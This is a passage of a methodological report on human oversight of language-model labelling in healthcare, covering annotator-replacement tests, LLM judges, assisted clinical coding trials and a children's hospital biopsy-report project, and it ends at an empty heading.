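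The company estimates that the resulting labels are about as accurate as those from two people working independently. The random check is too small to support this, since the error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent after no errors in 24 answers. The experts also seem to have confirmed or rejected GPT-5's answers instead of labelling blind, which makes agreement more likely. The design is still good, because experts reviewed the low-confidence answers, correcting five, and also checked a random sample of the answers that GPT-5 was more sure about. The audit would have been convincing if they had labelled a random sample of 300 blind.

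### When a model can replace an annotator

Suppose three clinicians label every summary in the audit and the hospital wants a model to replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether the model is good enough. The test leaves out each clinician in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining clinicians, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if, after this allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the clinicians.

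That test requires the same people to label every item, which busy clinicians may not manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the humans' agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the model included may fall as low as 0.56. The model passes only if the data rule out a larger fall with 95 per cent confidence.

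Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of them a collection of hospital notes. Models passed in 35 per cent of the 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 47 per cent when each used its best prompt. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. A model that passes on one of a hospital's labels may fail on another, or may fail after someone rewrites the prompt.

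One of the image datasets had independent correct answers, so the researchers could check the test against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the human annotators, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

About 100 items were often enough, but with three clinicians labelling each item, that is still 300 readings, as many as in the zero-error audit. A pass means that the model is an acceptable substitute for a typical member of the group, who might be a tired junior doctor. Unlike the audit, the test doesn't put an upper limit on the number of wrong labels among the 8,000. It also can't detect a mistake that the clinicians and the model all make, and it means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues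 recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Models as judges

A team could also use a second model to judge whether the first model's labels are correct. The evidence on such judges in medicine is growing fast, but little of it concerns labelling. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, though agreement varied widely by task. Only two of the 28 studies on processing clinical text dealt with extracting structured data.

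Many researchers also do little to check their LLM judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies. Of these, 13 involved no human experts, 36 included no tests for bias, and none examined whether a judge's decisions stayed stable over time.

Model judges can do well on narrow questions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as a judge for tasks such as finding the final diagnosis in another model's answer. A clinician checked the results, and every judge had precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96.

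Language model judges do worse on broad questions about quality. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* compared six openly available models with experts on German clinical summaries and letters. Replacing the experts with a model changed 57 per cent of the ratings on individual texts and left 10 per cent of clinical errors undetected.

The most worrying weakness for the bleeding project is that LLM judges often miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made 500 flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge that could read the transcript scored the flawed copy below the original, with 0.5 being the rate expected by chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts,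 but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Rewording the question and taking votes didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. The better of two versions correctly flagged 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the intact ones. A team could similarly replace "Did the first model miss anything?" with separate questions about black stool, a transfusion, a fall in haemoglobin and each possible site of bleeding. At that detection rate, though, the check would still miss most omissions.

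Judges may also be too strict. The judge in the immunotherapy study was systematically harsher than the experts, so a team that relied on it would have underrated its own labels. A hospital can still use a judge to sort suspicious summaries into a separate stratum. If the clinician also labels a random sample of the summaries the judge approved, the corrected count will be sound whether the judge is strict or lenient.

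### When the experts are wrong

Clinicians' labels are sometimes wrong, although all of the above treats them as correct. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiation oncology notes, about 7.5 per cent of the values staff had entered in routine work did not match manual review. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, a model found a patient outcome that human reviewers had missed.

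A few mistakes by the expert can have a large effect on an audit, because the correction depends on a small number of records. If 4 of the 13 "missed" bleeds were the clinician's errors, the model's net undercount in the sample would be 6 instead of 10, and the corrected rate would be 10.2 per cent instead of 11.0. A clinician who mislabels 1 per cent of summaries would wrongly mark about three of a perfect model's 300 labels as errors.

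The usual remedy is to have two clinicians independently label every summary in the sample and a third settle any disagreements. This catches most mistakes made by one clinician, but not those made by both. It also doubles the reading time to about 33 hours for 500 summaries, not counting adjudication.

Comparing the labels with the model's can expose some of the mistakes that two clinicians share. If both say "no bleed" and the model's label is "bleed", a senior haematologist can review the text. As with a single clinician, though, reviewing only the disagreements makes the model look slightly better than it is.

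In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) offer a way to concentrate on disagreements without this bias. The expert reviews disagreements more often, but cases of agreement keep a known chance of review, and the analysis weights them accordingly. Suppose the two clinicians and the model all agree on 450 of the 500 summaries. The haematologist could read the other 50 and a random 45 of the 450. Each of those 45 stands for ten summaries, so a mistake in one would count ten times. In Chew and Williams's simulations, this reduced the typical error of the final estimates by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, provided the first two readers' labels were reasonably informative.

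The haematologist can be wrong too, so Chew and Williams define the correct label for a subjective question as the one adjudication would give. An audit that uses this definition can't detect mistakes in the guidelines themselves. If the guidelines wrongly exclude bleeding after a minor procedure, a model and three clinicians who all follow them will agree on "no bleed", and the audit will record no error.

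## Human involvement at three stages of clinical coding

Each patient's record needs its own codes, because a hospital can't bill an insurer for a corrected total. In many countries, a clinical coder reads the record after the patient has gone home and chooses a code for every condition that affected the stay.

The invented line from the first of the 10,000 summaries was "78F on warfarin for AF, admitted with melaena, Hb 71, 2 units red cells given." An American coder would probably assign K92.1 for the melaena, I48.91 for the atrial fibrillation and Z79.01 for long-term use of an anticoagulant. If the doctor had blamed the warfarin, the coder would add T45.515A, for an adverse effect of an anticoagulant.

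The American version of ICD-10 has more than 70,000 codes, too many for anyone to remember, and *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes how coders find the right ones. The codes form a tree, but similar illnesses can sit on distant branches, and sepsis appears 39 times across several chapters. Coders therefore start with an alphabetical index, which lists sepsis due to anthrax (A22.7) separately from sepsis after a procedure (T81.44). They then check the tree for a more specific code. They also have to follow 115 pages of guidelines, some of which fix the order of the codes; for example, Alzheimer's disease must come before dementia.

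The coder has to do all this for every condition while keeping the rest of the record in mind. Coders at one Chinese hospital handle about 300 cases a month, at 32 to 34 minutes a case (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*). In Taiwan, an inpatient record takes 22 minutes on average (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*). Many hospitals have a backlog, so *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (2024) treats the order in which coders receive cases as a separate problem.

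Even so, the codes are often wrong. A national survey in China put the accuracy of diagnosis coding at about 67 per cent. Junior doctors do much of the coding in Scandinavia. Norwegian auditors reviewed selected records from 2017 and found errors in up to 40 per cent of the main diagnoses for lung disease. Chomutare (2025) cites their findings in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*.

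### What a coder's sign-off commits the hospital to

A wrong research label usually makes a study slightly less accurate, but a wrong clinical code can change what a hospital earns. *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* warns that coding errors can cost hospitals money. Errors that lead a hospital to overbill can be worse, because the US False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly bills the government falsely. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so approving a model's codes without reading the record would be hard to defend.

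Coders also have less freedom to interpret a note than research annotators do. A haemoglobin of 71 and a transfusion strongly suggest anaemia, so an annotator might reasonably label it. Under American guidelines, coders can't code an abnormal test result unless the doctor has noted its significance, so a coder who suspects anaemia has to ask the doctor. Whether a coder can code a "likely GI bleed" depends on the setting. American outpatient coders must ignore diagnoses that are only suspected, but inpatient coders follow a different rule. A model could therefore infer the correct diagnosis and still produce an improper code.

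### First stage: labels from doctors' disease lists

Gao and colleagues developed CliniCoCo with records from two Chinese hospitals. The system involves coders in preparing the training data, adjusting the model's predictions and making the final decision.

Doctors at these hospitals write a long free-text account of each admission and a short list of disease names. The list looks like a ready-made set of labels, but it has many faults. A doctor may write "stroke" without saying whether a clot or a bleed caused it, name the wrong disease, or leave one out. CliniCoCo uses the lists anyway:

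1. Software compares each name on the list with the standard ICD names and assigns the closest code. This matching is about 90 per cent accurate, but the labels also inherit the doctor's mistakes, so they are noisy.
2. Coders receive a first batch of records to label properly. The software chooses them so that every code appears in at least two, judging by the noisy labels.
3. The software counts the coders' labels and fills the next batch with records that seem to contain codes still short of examples.
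4. The process stops when every code has a set minimum number of clean examples.

This is a form of selective annotation. Compared with a version that picked most of the later records at random, it raised F1 by roughly one to three points for less common groups of diseases, where examples were scarce, but hardly changed it for common ones such as heart disease.

The method can miss useful records because it relies on the doctor's list to identify them. If doctors at a hospital routinely leave depression off the list, the software will have trouble finding records of depression for the coders, however clearly the free text describes it.

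### Second stage: training and similar cases

CliniCoCo's model learns first from records with no disease list, then from the noisy labels, and last from labels that coders have checked. It uses the noisy labels only to learn which records resemble each other, since two records that share four noisy codes probably describe similar patients even if one of the four is wrong. It then uses the checked labels to learn which codes to assign.

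The noisy labels were very useful. With 50 codes at the first hospital, the full system reached an F1 of 0.84, and leaving out the noisy records reduced it to 0.71. Leaving out the records with no disease list reduced the full system's F1 by only about 0.01.

When a new record arrives, the system also looks up the three most similar records that coders have labelled. It combines their codes with the model's own prediction:

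final score = 0.3 × score from similar cases + 0.7 × model's score

The closest case has the most influence. Suppose the three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two carry the code for melaena, so the code's score from the cases is 0.8. If its score from the model is 0.45, the final score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.45, or about 0.56. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would suggest a code that the model alone would have left out.

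Performance on rare codes remained poor. When the researchers included all the codes, 671 at one hospital and 579 at the other, F1 was still 0.77 and 0.73, but those scores mostly reflect common diagnoses. When every code counted equally, F1 was only 0.25 and 0.20. Many codes had few or no records for coders to label, and choosing batches well can't supply examples missing from the collection.

### Third stage: the coder's screen

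The coder then sees the suggested codes. A slider sets how confident the model must be before a code appears, and a heatmap colours the words that most influenced each suggestion. The coder can also open the similar past cases to see how colleagues coded them.

Coders who tried the system tended to prefer a slightly low slider setting, which showed more codes, including wrong ones. They also liked the past cases and thought less experienced coders might benefit most. In *Enhancing Clinical Coding through Interactive Machine Learning*, Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2024) instead had the model propose codes one at a time, with a person in the loop.

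### How many records coders need to label

Gao and colleagues tested how much labelling was worthwhile by varying the number of coder-labelled records while 30 per cent of the entries in the disease lists were wrong, vague or missing. With 1,500 labelled admissions and three times as many noisy ones, F1 was 0.829. Another 1,500 labelled admissions raised it by 0.014. A coder handling 300 cases a month would need five months to label them, so stopping at 1,500 looks sensible.

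Experts had coded the whole collection before this experiment, and the simulation revealed their reference labels for each record it selected instead of having coders label records batch by batch. The simulated coders therefore never disagreed with the labels used for scoring. Real coders make many mistakes, according to the national survey. A hospital that labelled 1,500 records in the ordinary way should expect a lower score, and it might gain more from having two people code some of those records than from labelling additional ones.

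F1 also fell as the doctors' lists became less accurate, although reducing the error rate below 20 to 30 per cent brought smaller gains. The model scored 0.814 on the original lists, without simulated errors, and the researchers took this to suggest that 30 to 40 per cent of the real entries were faulty. The doctors are in effect the first annotators, so spending a few minutes teaching them to write "ischaemic stroke" might save coders a good deal of work.

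### The nine-coder pilot

Gao and colleagues tested the screen with nine coders from a third hospital. The coders were seniors with more than five years in the job, juniors with one to five, and interns with less than one. Each coder worked on the same ten records, either with the full system, with the model's suggestions but not the extra aids, or manually.

Both kinds of assistance cut coding time to about 10 to 12 minutes a record, 30 to 40 per cent less than manual coding. The full system took slightly longer than plain suggestions, probably because people used the extra controls, but its users were more accurate. They were also much better at correcting errors in the doctors' lists, especially missing diagnoses.

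The reported rise in senior coders' F1 with assistance, from 0.72 to more than 0.93, compares different people, because each participant used only one of the three modes. Nine participants were split across three experience groups and three modes, an average of one person per combination. The gap could therefore largely be the difference between two individuals, and ten records are too few to rule that out.

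Interns gained the most from assistance, with precision and recall about 25 points higher than in manual coding. Yet the assisted interns still did worse than the model would have done alone, so they must have rejected good suggestions or added bad codes more often than they fixed its errors. Assisted juniors and seniors did better than either the model or the unassisted coders. With so few people these results are only suggestive, but they are consistent with the idea that a weak reviewer can make a good model's output less accurate.

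### Trials of assisted coding

Chomutare's larger trial tested Easy-ICD, a Norwegian tool that suggests five to seven codes for a note. Fifteen coders, nurses and doctors from Norway and Sweden each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries, ten long and ten short. The tool cut the typical coding time by 123 seconds, or 46 per cent, on the long notes, which averaged 307 words, but saved no time on the short ones. Accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent on long notes and from 60 to 70 per cent on short ones, but both differences could be due to chance.

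Chomutare concludes that such tools suit long notes best. Differences between the two groups could also explain the result, because one group had the tool for the long notes and the other had it for the short ones.

| | First group (9 people) | Second group (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds, without the tool | 121.5 seconds, with the tool |
| Short notes, median time | 119 seconds, with the tool | 101.5 seconds, without the tool |
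| More than five years' experience | 6 | 5 |
| From Sweden | 3 | 5 |

The second group had more experience and was mostly reading notes in its own language. If its members needed 38 per cent less time than the first group on any note, and the tool saved everyone 27 per cent, the medians would be almost exactly those observed. The tool probably does save time, but the trial can't show that it saves more on long notes than on short ones. The trial also covered only digestive diseases, with 415 codes in the training data, and a single senior coder set most of the reference answers.

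Dai and colleagues ran a trial during routine work at a Taiwanese hospital. Ten certified coders handled 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks, and the researchers rotated three models and manual coding from week to week. Coding was faster with every model. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, even though its F1 on the trial records was only 0.53, compared with 0.75 for BioMistral, the best of the three. PubMedGPT-2 proposed about a third fewer codes, so coders may simply have had less to check. If so, time saved is a poor guide for a hospital choosing a model.

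Coders used a model for 37 per cent of summaries in October and 91 per cent in December, so most of the manual coding happened early in the trial. Some of the saving could therefore reflect practice or a change in the mix of patients, although practice is a less likely explanation because the coders had used the same screen without AI since early 2023. One coder close to retirement refused to use the AI and left the trial.

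The Taiwanese model, an improved version of BioMistral, scored 0.78 on the trial records but 0.64 at a second hospital, where doctors organised their notes differently. Dai and colleagues also warn about the medical history section, which helps a model find more codes but contains many old conditions that played no part in the current stay. Coding these conditions could amount to overbilling.

### Looking codes up instead of learning them

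CliniCoCo and the Taiwanese models have to learn codes from examples, which is why rare codes are hard for them. Motzfeldt and colleagues instead gave language models the same reference books that coders use. Their system, Code Like Humans, works in four steps:

1. Find phrases in the note that might justify a code.
2. Look each phrase up in the alphabetical index.
3. Check the candidate codes against the tree and the guidelines for that chapter.
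4. Remove conflicts and put the remaining codes in order.

Code Like Humans can assign any of the 70,000 clinical codes, including ones with no training examples. In 2025 its best version reached an F1 of 0.43 on a set of hospital charts, while PLM-ICD, an older model trained on coded records from the same hospital, reached 0.48. When every code counted equally, Code Like Humans scored slightly higher, at 0.28 against 0.25. Each system produced exactly the right set of codes for only 2 per cent of charts. Motzfeldt and colleagues concluded that such systems should assist coders, not replace them.

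Most of the missing codes were lost in the first step, which found evidence for 62 per cent of the correct codes. It overlooked phrases such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke) and "quit smoking", as well as the drug names "warfarin" and "coumadin". Overlooking those drug names would directly harm the bleeding project.

Newer models have made the approach much stronger on rare codes. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, ran Code Like Humans with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. They compared it with PLM-ICD and with an agent that used the same Claude model but could search the reference books in any order. They counted a code as rare if it appeared no more than 100 times in PLM-ICD's training data.

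| System | F1, rare codes | F1, common codes | F1, injuries and their causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Code Like Humans | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Agent with free search | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 to 0.36 |

The last column gives a range because Yock and colleagues scored rare, less common and common codes separately. Injuries are difficult because one event needs several codes. If a woman breaks her wrist falling in her kitchen, her record needs one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the kitchen. Code Like Humans, which follows fixed steps, almost never found all the codes for an injury. The chapters that cover injuries also include T45.515A, the code for a bleed that a doctor attributes to warfarin.

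The agent with free search did better but still missed many injury codes, and between 66 and 86 per cent of those it missed had never appeared in any of its searches. For example, the guidelines call for a code for the place of an accident, but little in the note prompts anyone to look for one. By contrast, across the models tested, agents had looked up the full official entry for most of the wrong codes before submitting them. These mistakes come from misjudging whether a condition belongs on the list, so more reference material is unlikely to fix them.

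### When two sets of codes are both defensible

Some of these "wrong" codes may be right. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared the codes that two teams gave the same 110 outpatient notes. On average, 73 per cent of the distinct codes given to a note were chosen by both teams. Clinical coders then audited every code and judged nearly nine in ten defensible. Removing the rest raised the overlap only to 77 per cent.

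Shing and colleagues call the remaining difference "style". One team may code every condition in the note, while another codes only those the doctor treated that day. To test the effect of style, the researchers had a model examine 150 coded records from each source and describe the coders' habits on scales from one to five, then added the description to a second model's prompt. F1 rose by 15 to 26 points on the four outpatient collections, with no further training. It fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on hospital discharge summaries, perhaps because the researchers had designed the scales for much shorter outpatient records.

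Here too, a hospital gains more from stating a rule once than from correcting codes one by one. But a rule drawn from past codes will reproduce past habits, including bad ones. Shing and colleagues note that some habits, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor called only "probable", come close to the limits of compliance. A senior coder should therefore decide which habits to keep before a model applies them to every patient.

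### Evidence for each code

A coder can check a suggestion much faster if the screen shows the sentence that supports it. CliniCoCo's heatmaps are meant to do this, but they use attention weights, numbers inside the model that reflect how much each word contributes to a code, and these may not pick out the right words. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared three attention-based models against evidence that people had marked for each code in 150 discharge summaries. Each model's 200 highest-weighted tokens matched the human evidence with an F1 of only 0.03 to 0.05. Passages picked by Gemini 2 Flash, a general language model, scored 0.30.

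When one of the models was given only its 200 highlighted tokens, it lost just 10 per cent of its performance on the 50 most common codes. So a heatmap can show fairly accurately what a model relied on and still be of little use to a coder, who needs a reason that would satisfy an auditor.

Gemini's passages have a different weakness. The researchers gave it the code and asked for supporting text, and a model can often find text that seems to support even a wrong code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) warns that explanations can make people trust a system too much or too little. For a condition in the medical history, a coder would need to see whether the doctor did anything about it during this stay, which a quotation that merely names the disease doesn't show.

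For each of five common codes, Li and colleagues added five expert-marked records to Gemini's prompt. Gemini's agreement with the evidence people had marked rose by 40 to 50 per cent on average. For Z79.01, long-term use of an anticoagulant, the overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.46. That is still low, possibly because a note can mention the drug in many places and people differ over which ones to mark.

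Marked evidence can also make training more efficient. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 200,000 short phrases paired with codes, then on 248 full records with the evidence marked. Software had extracted or written most of the phrases. Choosing from the full set of codes, the model reached an F1 of 0.67 on outpatient notes and 0.57 on hospital charts. The best systems built on GPT-5 scored 0.62 and 0.46. A model of the same size trained on about 120,000 full records, without marked evidence, scored 0.48 and 0.47.

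### Where coding still needs a coder

The first of CliniCoCo's stages needs much less of a coder's time than it did in 2024. Systems that look codes up don't need examples of each code, and Zhang and colleagues used only a sixth of the 1,500 fully labelled records that CliniCoCo recommends. The hours saved would be better spent writing down the hospital's coding policy and blind-coding a random sample of its records, since the Taiwanese results show how far accuracy can fall at a new site.

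The second stage mostly reuses coders' past decisions. When the rules change, a similar case from three years ago may carry a code that is no longer correct. Someone has to recode or remove those cases, or the system will keep recommending outdated codes.

A coder still needs to make the final decision. Suppose a hospital stay needs 15 codes and the model's precision and recall are both 0.60, roughly the level of the better systems. The model will suggest nine correct codes and six wrong ones, and miss six of the codes the stay needs. Some of those errors will be differences of style or faults in the reference codes, but even half as many errors would be too many for an unchecked bill.

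Finding the six missing codes is the harder part of the coder's job. For long inpatient records, the coder should read the main documents before relying on the suggestions. Simple rules can help with predictable gaps, for instance by prompting the coder for the cause and place of every injury or the reason for every long-term drug. For a short outpatient note with one or two diagnoses, a quick check may be enough once a blind sample has shown that the model codes such notes well.

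The experience of the person who approves the codes also matters. If the pilot's result for interns holds up, a hospital that has its least experienced staff approve the model's codes could end up with worse codes than the model produced. Interns would learn more safely by coding records that a senior coder has already finalised, then comparing their codes with the senior's. As in the industrial plants Bainbridge described, a hospital that gives all its routine coding to a model will need another way to train the senior coders who check the model's work.

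## A hospital project with three clinician meetings

A hospital that bills for its work employs coders, but a research project often has to borrow a consultant for a few hours. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues met clinicians three times in three months for help labelling 2,111 kidney biopsy reports at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. They wanted a lighter alternative to CliniCoCo and, following Montani's argument, consulted the clinicians only on questions of context.

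The work began in 2024 as a five-month internship for Avish Vijayaraghavan, a doctoral student. NHS England's brief, *Evaluating NER-focussed models and LLMs for identifying key entities in histopathology reports*, was to compare language models with older tools that mark phrases in a text, and to examine how either could fit into "human annotation cycles".

The reports could not leave the hospital's servers, so the team used very small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. Google's Gemma 2 was slow, taking about 37 seconds a report, but would still process the whole collection in under a day.

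### The meetings and the guidelines

A kidney biopsy report describes a sliver of tissue seen under a microscope. Much of the report concerns the glomeruli, the tiny knots of blood vessels that filter the blood. The pathologist counts them and notes how many are sclerosed, or scarred. The scarring is "global" if it affects a whole glomerulus and "segmental" if it affects only part of one.

The clinicians came in at these points:

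1. Before any labelling, a consultant in paediatric pathology helped the team choose seven labels, such as the number of glomeruli and the final diagnosis.
2. The team labelled 100 reports over two weeks and noted where the wording varied or the right answer was unclear.
3. In later meetings, clinicians helped to refine the guidelines and the worked examples that would go into the prompts.
4. Once the system was in use, a clinician would check reports on which two models disagreed.

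Vijayaraghavan and colleagues point out that the later touchpoints could go on indefinitely, so they planned for experts with very little time. They could also adapt the Banff classification, an international standard for grading transplant biopsies, as a starting point.

Under one guideline, if a report gives the number of glomeruli and describes no abnormalities, the annotator records zero sclerosed (scarred) glomeruli rather than leaving the number blank or writing "unknown". The sentence "There are 10 glomeruli" on its own therefore provides four answers: 10 glomeruli in total, none globally sclerosed, none segmentally sclerosed and none abnormal in any other way. A tool that marks phrases has nothing to mark for the three negative answers, which is one reason the team switched to asking a language model questions.

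Different rules apply when a report omits one or both layers of the kidney, the cortex and the medulla. If it mentions only one, the guidelines treat the other as absent from the sample. If it mentions neither, the annotator should assume that the sample contains cortex. A pathologist needs only a minute to explain these two rules, which a model can't be expected to infer.

The published guidelines also reverse the kidney's anatomy, describing the cortex as the inside and the medulla as the outside. A pathologist would spot this at once, which suggests that no clinician checked the guidelines line by line. The mistake probably did no harm, because the shortened rules in the prompt omit these descriptions.

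### Two rounds of relabelling

The team expanded the seven labels to nine. It split sclerosed glomeruli into global and segmental, for example, and allowed words as well as percentages for chronic change (long-term scarring and shrinkage in the rest of the tissue), because pathologists often write "mild" instead of a number. The team twice relabelled every report it had already done because the label scheme had changed after meetings with clinicians. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say this is why they stopped at 400 reports.

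Some of that work may have been avoidable. A report with no sclerosed glomeruli under the old scheme must have zero of each type under the new one, so nobody needs to reread it for that change. Showing a clinician some difficult reports earlier might also have helped. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues now advise other teams to try a model after labelling the first 10 reports and use the results to refine the scheme. A change at that point means relabelling 10 reports instead of 100 or more.

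### Who made the reference labels

The project's code page and paper differ on who labelled the 400 reports. According to the code page, gosh-dre's *Resource-Constrained Annotation Workflows for Paediatric Histopathology Reports*, "the clinical expert" labelled them. In the paper, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues write that "we" labelled them, and they describe the workflow as shifting work to data scientists.

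Data scientists very probably did the labelling. The reports average 854 words, so reading 400 of them in full takes about 24 hours at an ordinary speed, and the team had to relabel twice. This work would not fit into three meetings. The paper's credits list Vijayaraghavan and Pavithra Rajendran, who leads language and image processing at the hospital's research unit, under "investigation", and Neil Sebire, the unit's clinical lead, under "clinical interpretation". The code page may only describe how another hospital should use the software.

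The accuracy figures therefore measure how often a model agreed with data scientists who were applying rules they had worked out with clinicians. If the data scientists misunderstood a rule and wrote the misunderstanding into the prompt, a model that repeated it would be scored as correct. The first 100 reports also shaped the guidelines and then made up a quarter of the test, which probably raises the models' scores slightly.

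A second annotator would have given the scores a benchmark. For *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) used trained medical students to label kidney cancer reports, and three other collections were labelled in a similar way. The researchers then measured how well a small model and a second annotator each agreed with the first annotator. After training on labelled reports, the model did about as well as the second annotator on all four collections, although with only 72 kidney reports in the test, it could have been up to 13.5 percentage points worse and still passed. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the apparent errors at Great Ormond Street were cases where two careful people would also have disagreed.

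### Rules, examples or both

The team ran each model with and without the guidelines, and with and without two invented, labelled reports. The figures are the percentages of labels that matched the reference.

| Model | Neither | Guidelines only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 67.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 45.5 | 64.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
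| Phi-3.5, more compressed | 74.5 | 81.8 | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| Phi-3.5, less compressed | 73.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

Guidelines alone added 7 to 19 points. Examples alone added 6 to 38 points for four of the models and lowered the fifth model's score by 10 points. Using both gave little or no benefit over the better of the two.

Some of these differences have little to do with understanding the reports. Without guidelines or examples, Llama 3.2 left out closing brackets in 210 of its 400 answers, so the software couldn't read them. With two examples, only one answer was unreadable, so part of the 38-point gain may have come from better formatting. When given guidelines and examples together, both versions of Phi-3.5 began producing nonsense after roughly 320 to 340 reports. The team suspected the laptop's limited memory, among other causes.

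The other three models are a better test of whether guidelines and examples together improve on either alone. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 scored the same with both as with examples alone, and Qwen 2.5 scored lower with both than with guidelines alone. A well-chosen example may already contain most of the rules a small model can use. The guidelines are still worth writing because clinicians can read the rules and object to them, and annotators need them too.

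Gemma 2, a tiny model from 2024, was 84.3 per cent accurate, so it got an average of 1.4 of the nine labels wrong in each report. *Machine Learning as a Multifaceted Tool in Glomerular Diseases*, a review, cites a study of pathology reports in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 had error rates of about 5 per cent on simple cases and 10 per cent on complex ones. A hospital starting now could probably find a better model to run on its own machines.

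### Easy labels and hard ones

Accuracy varied widely between labels. Gemma 2 was right about the presence of cortex in 96 per cent of reports and about the number of glomeruli in 95 per cent. It scored 79.5 per cent on chronic change, while the other models ranged from 50 to 73 per cent. It scored 75 per cent on abnormal glomeruli, the best score of the five models.

The definition of "abnormal glomeruli" may be part of the trouble, because it excludes sclerosis (scarring). A report that describes many scarred glomeruli can therefore be correctly labelled "no", and anyone who relies on the ordinary meaning of "abnormal" could get this wrong. A name such as "abnormality other than scarring" might help more than another paragraph of guidelines. For chronic change, the model has to combine two kinds of damage that may appear in different sentences, ignore chronic inflammation, and match words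 such as "minimal" to a range of percentages.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance for segmentally sclerosed glomeruli, as it is for rare bleeds. The count was zero in 359 of the 400 reports, so a program that always wrote zero would have scored 89.8 per cent, more than Gemma 2's 82.3.

### What the review queue would miss

The team gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 the guidelines and examples, then compared the two models to decide which reports a clinician should check. With nine labels for each of 400 reports, there were 3,600 decisions.

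| Result | Decisions | Would the models' answers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,304 | No |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 504 | No |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 295 | Yes |
| One right and one wrong | 497 | Yes |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the decisions needed review, counting every row except the first. This includes the 504 on which the models gave the same wrong answer, which can be identified only from the reference labels. A new report has no reference labels, so the software can flag only disagreements between the models. By these counts, it would flag 792 decisions, or 22 per cent. Of the 2,808 it did not flag, 504, or 18 per cent, would be wrong.

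The clinician might see even less than that, because the software flags whole reports. The team set the threshold at disagreement on 32 per cent of the labels, so the software flags a report only if the models differ on at least three of the nine. No one would review a report on which the models differ only about whether the kidney was a transplant.

### A faulty judge

The counts in the table are unreliable because two of the nine labels, final diagnosis and chronic change, can be phrases. Software can check whether two numbers match, but deciding whether "no rejection" matches "no rejection, chronic changes" takes some judgement. The team used a small Llama 3.2 model for these comparisons, and it was wrong in about one in ten. (The model has one billion parameters according to the paper and three billion according to gosh-dre.)

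The judge made more of these mistakes when it had to compare three answers in pairs. It could mark both models' diagnoses as matching the reference but not each other. Gemma 2 was right on 88.5 per cent of final diagnoses when scored alone, but on 7.3 per cent in the three-way comparison.

The separate scores show roughly how large the distortion was. Gemma 2 got 46 final diagnoses wrong and Llama 3.2 got 35 wrong, so at most 81 reports had a wrong final diagnosis from either model. The three-way comparison put 387 final diagnoses in the review queue, all marked high priority. If the separate scores are about right, at least 306 of the 772 high-priority items were false alarms. A busy clinician might soon stop taking that queue seriously.

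The figure of 504 identical errors, 14 per cent of all decisions, is also too high if the separate scores are right. Both models were wrong in 271 decisions on the seven labels that didn't need the judge. Given those scores, there can be at most 35 more shared errors for final diagnosis and 82 for chronic change, a total of 388. On the seven labels alone, about 8 to 11 per cent of the unflagged answers would be wrong. That is a fairer estimate than 18 per cent, though it leaves out two of the labels that researchers would probably want most.

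### Shared errors on the transplant label

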